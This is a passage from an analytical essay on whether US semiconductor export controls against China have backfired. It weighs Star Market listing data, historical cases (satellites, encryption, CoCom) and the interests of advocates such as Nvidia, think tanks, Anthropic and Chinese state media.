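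If so, the *number* of chokepoint companies listing each year probably fell. KPMG (2025) counts 15 Star Market listings in 2024 and 18 in 2025. Subtracting these and the 11 in early 2026 from 229 leaves about 185, nearly all of them in 2022 and 2023. If 120 were in 2022 and 8% were chokepoint companies, that year had about ten. One in five of the 11 listings in early 2026 is two. TechRadar seems to confuse a share with a count when it says the number of such companies more than doubled.

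Shares of such small totals also vary a lot by chance. If the true share had stayed at 9%, two or more of 11 listings would still be chokepoint companies about one time in four.

The larger problem is that Chinese officials decide who may list. The regulator began slowing new listings in August 2023, and when it hinted that it would ease the slowdown, Morgan Stanley's own analysts expected industrial and technology companies to benefit first, according to the South China Morning Post. Officials also suspended the Star Market's route for unprofitable companies in 2023 (The Wire China, 2025) and reopened the market to such companies in 2025. According to Deloitte (2025), listing reviews emphasize whether candidates fit national strategies. If a regulator rejects shampoo makers and approves chip equipment makers, the chokepoint share rises even if nobody founds a new company.

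That policy could itself be a reaction to the controls, which would make it a mediator, but the count can't show this because it has no comparison group. A researcher could compare chokepoint technologies that the US restricted with others that China imported freely, from Germany for instance, and see whether listings grew faster in the restricted group. Beginning the comparison before 2018 would also help. Demand is another possible cause. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) links the rush of chip listings to surging demand for AI computing power as well as to the national push for self-reliance. More listings may follow regardless of US policy, since Nurmamat (2026) reports in *Shanghai to launch ‘choke point’ tech funds, relax some pre-profit listing rules* that the city plans dedicated funds for these technologies and easier listings for AI companies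 without profits.

A listing shows that a company has raised money to work on a problem, not that it has solved the problem. TechRadar suggests that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight. The same month, Huawei could not meet Chinese demand for its AI chips.

### Satellites, encryption and the Cold War

Because the chip controls are recent, both camps also cite older controls as evidence. Critics often point to satellites. In 1998, amid accusations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress ordered the government to control exports of commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons. European manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts, American companies lost market share, and the government moved most such satellites back to ordinary export rules in 2014.

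The lost sales were real, but the telecoms crash that began in 2000 also hit satellite makers, and European companies were improving anyway. The rule was meant to keep rocket technology from China. Most Western satellites contained American parts, so Chinese rockets lost many foreign customers because of it. To call the rule a backfire in the strict sense, a critic would have to show that it made Chinese rockets better.

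Encryption is the critics' stronger case. For most of the 1990s the US let companies freely export only software with weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student found one in under four hours using a network of ordinary computers. Foreign programmers wrote strong encryption anyway, and the US dropped most of the limits in 2000. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the old weak keys. The policy therefore harmed security in the US itself. Whether it backfired overall depends on how many foreign messages American intelligence agencies read in the meantime, and that number is secret.

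Encryption is also a bad model for chips. Anyone who understood the published mathematics could write the software and copy it for free. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, and knowing how it works is not nearly enough to build one.

Supporters prefer the example of CoCom, the committee through which the US and its allies coordinated limits on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. By the end, Soviet computers and chips were many years behind. But the Soviet economy also made shoes and cars badly, and in the late 1960s its planners chose to copy IBM's computers, which tied them to designs that were already old. The allies didn't always keep to the limits either. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied machine tools and controls that could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's contribution to the Soviet lag is as hard to estimate as the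 effect of the chip controls. Modern China, with its large private companies and export markets, is also a very different target.

CSIS notes that China came to lead in solar cells and electric cars without American controls. That evidence is useful because both camps usually ignore technologies that were not restricted.

| | Country caught up | Country did not catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign controls | 8 | 12 |
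| No foreign controls | 12 | 8 |

Critics can list eight controls that "created" a competitor, and supporters can list twelve that held. Only the whole table shows that countries caught up 40% of the time under controls and 60% without, which suggests that controls slowed them. If countries had caught up only 20% of the time without controls, the same eight examples would be part of a record suggesting that controls sped them up. Even the complete table would be biased, since governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to master. Two or three famous cases can show how a backfire might happen, but not how often.

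### What the advocates want

Most people who know the chip trade well have a stake in it. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. Raimondo was defending a policy her own department ran, and the House Republicans who called it a failure were in the opposition party. Their interests help explain why they stressed different facts, both of which were true.

Nvidia would earn more under looser rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing in December 2026 that Huang had spent years raising his company's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix has the transcript). Even if she is right about his motives, that doesn't show what the controls do. Huang's best argument is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so selling to China keeps Chinese AI dependent on American technology and denies Huawei the customers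 it needs to improve. One could check this by measuring how much Chinese software has moved to Huawei's chips since 2022, and whether it moved faster where Nvidia's chips were hardest to get.

In his written statement, Huang does not claim that the controls backfired. He says America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, a principle most supporters of controls would accept. The remaining dispute is over how many chips China can have before that principle is at risk.

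ITIF, Castro's think tank, takes a position that suits American chip companies. Its strongest argument is that the restrictions endanger those companies' research budgets, though the AI boom has so far brought the leading companies more money than they lost in China.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, has opposed sales of advanced Nvidia chips there. Security think tanks sell no chips, but their influence and donations depend partly on how seriously people take foreign threats. The best argument on this side is arithmetic. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, an imported Nvidia chip adds to China's computing power without displacing a Chinese one. With 100 imported chips and a share s that merely replaces Huawei's, China gains the equivalent of

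100 × (1 − s).

While Huawei can't meet demand, s is close to zero. The argument will weaken when Huawei has spare capacity, and it ignores how a guaranteed market supports Huawei's investment in the meantime.

American AI companies have different business interests in export controls. Anthropic, which favours strict controls, competes with Chinese laboratories and buys from the same limited supply of advanced chips, so it gains in two ways if China gets fewer. Cloud companies that rented computing power to Chinese customers abroad lose from the November 2026 rule. Anthropic's interests don't affect whether its argument that the next few years matter most is right, but that argument relies on a forecast about AI that nobody can yet check. Export controls have also hurt Anthropic, which switched off two of its models because of the June 2026 licence rule.

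Chinese state media have an interest in persuading Washington that restrictions are futile. A typical headline, China Daily's *US move can't suppress growth of Chinese firms* (2026), claims that restrictions have little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they backfire. If Chinese companies would have grown just as fast anyway, which the Global Times account of demand and national policy allows for, the controls didn't create their success. Beijing's actions don't settle which claim its officials believe. In 2025 they accepted renewed access to the H20 in a trade truce and then discouraged companies from buying it.
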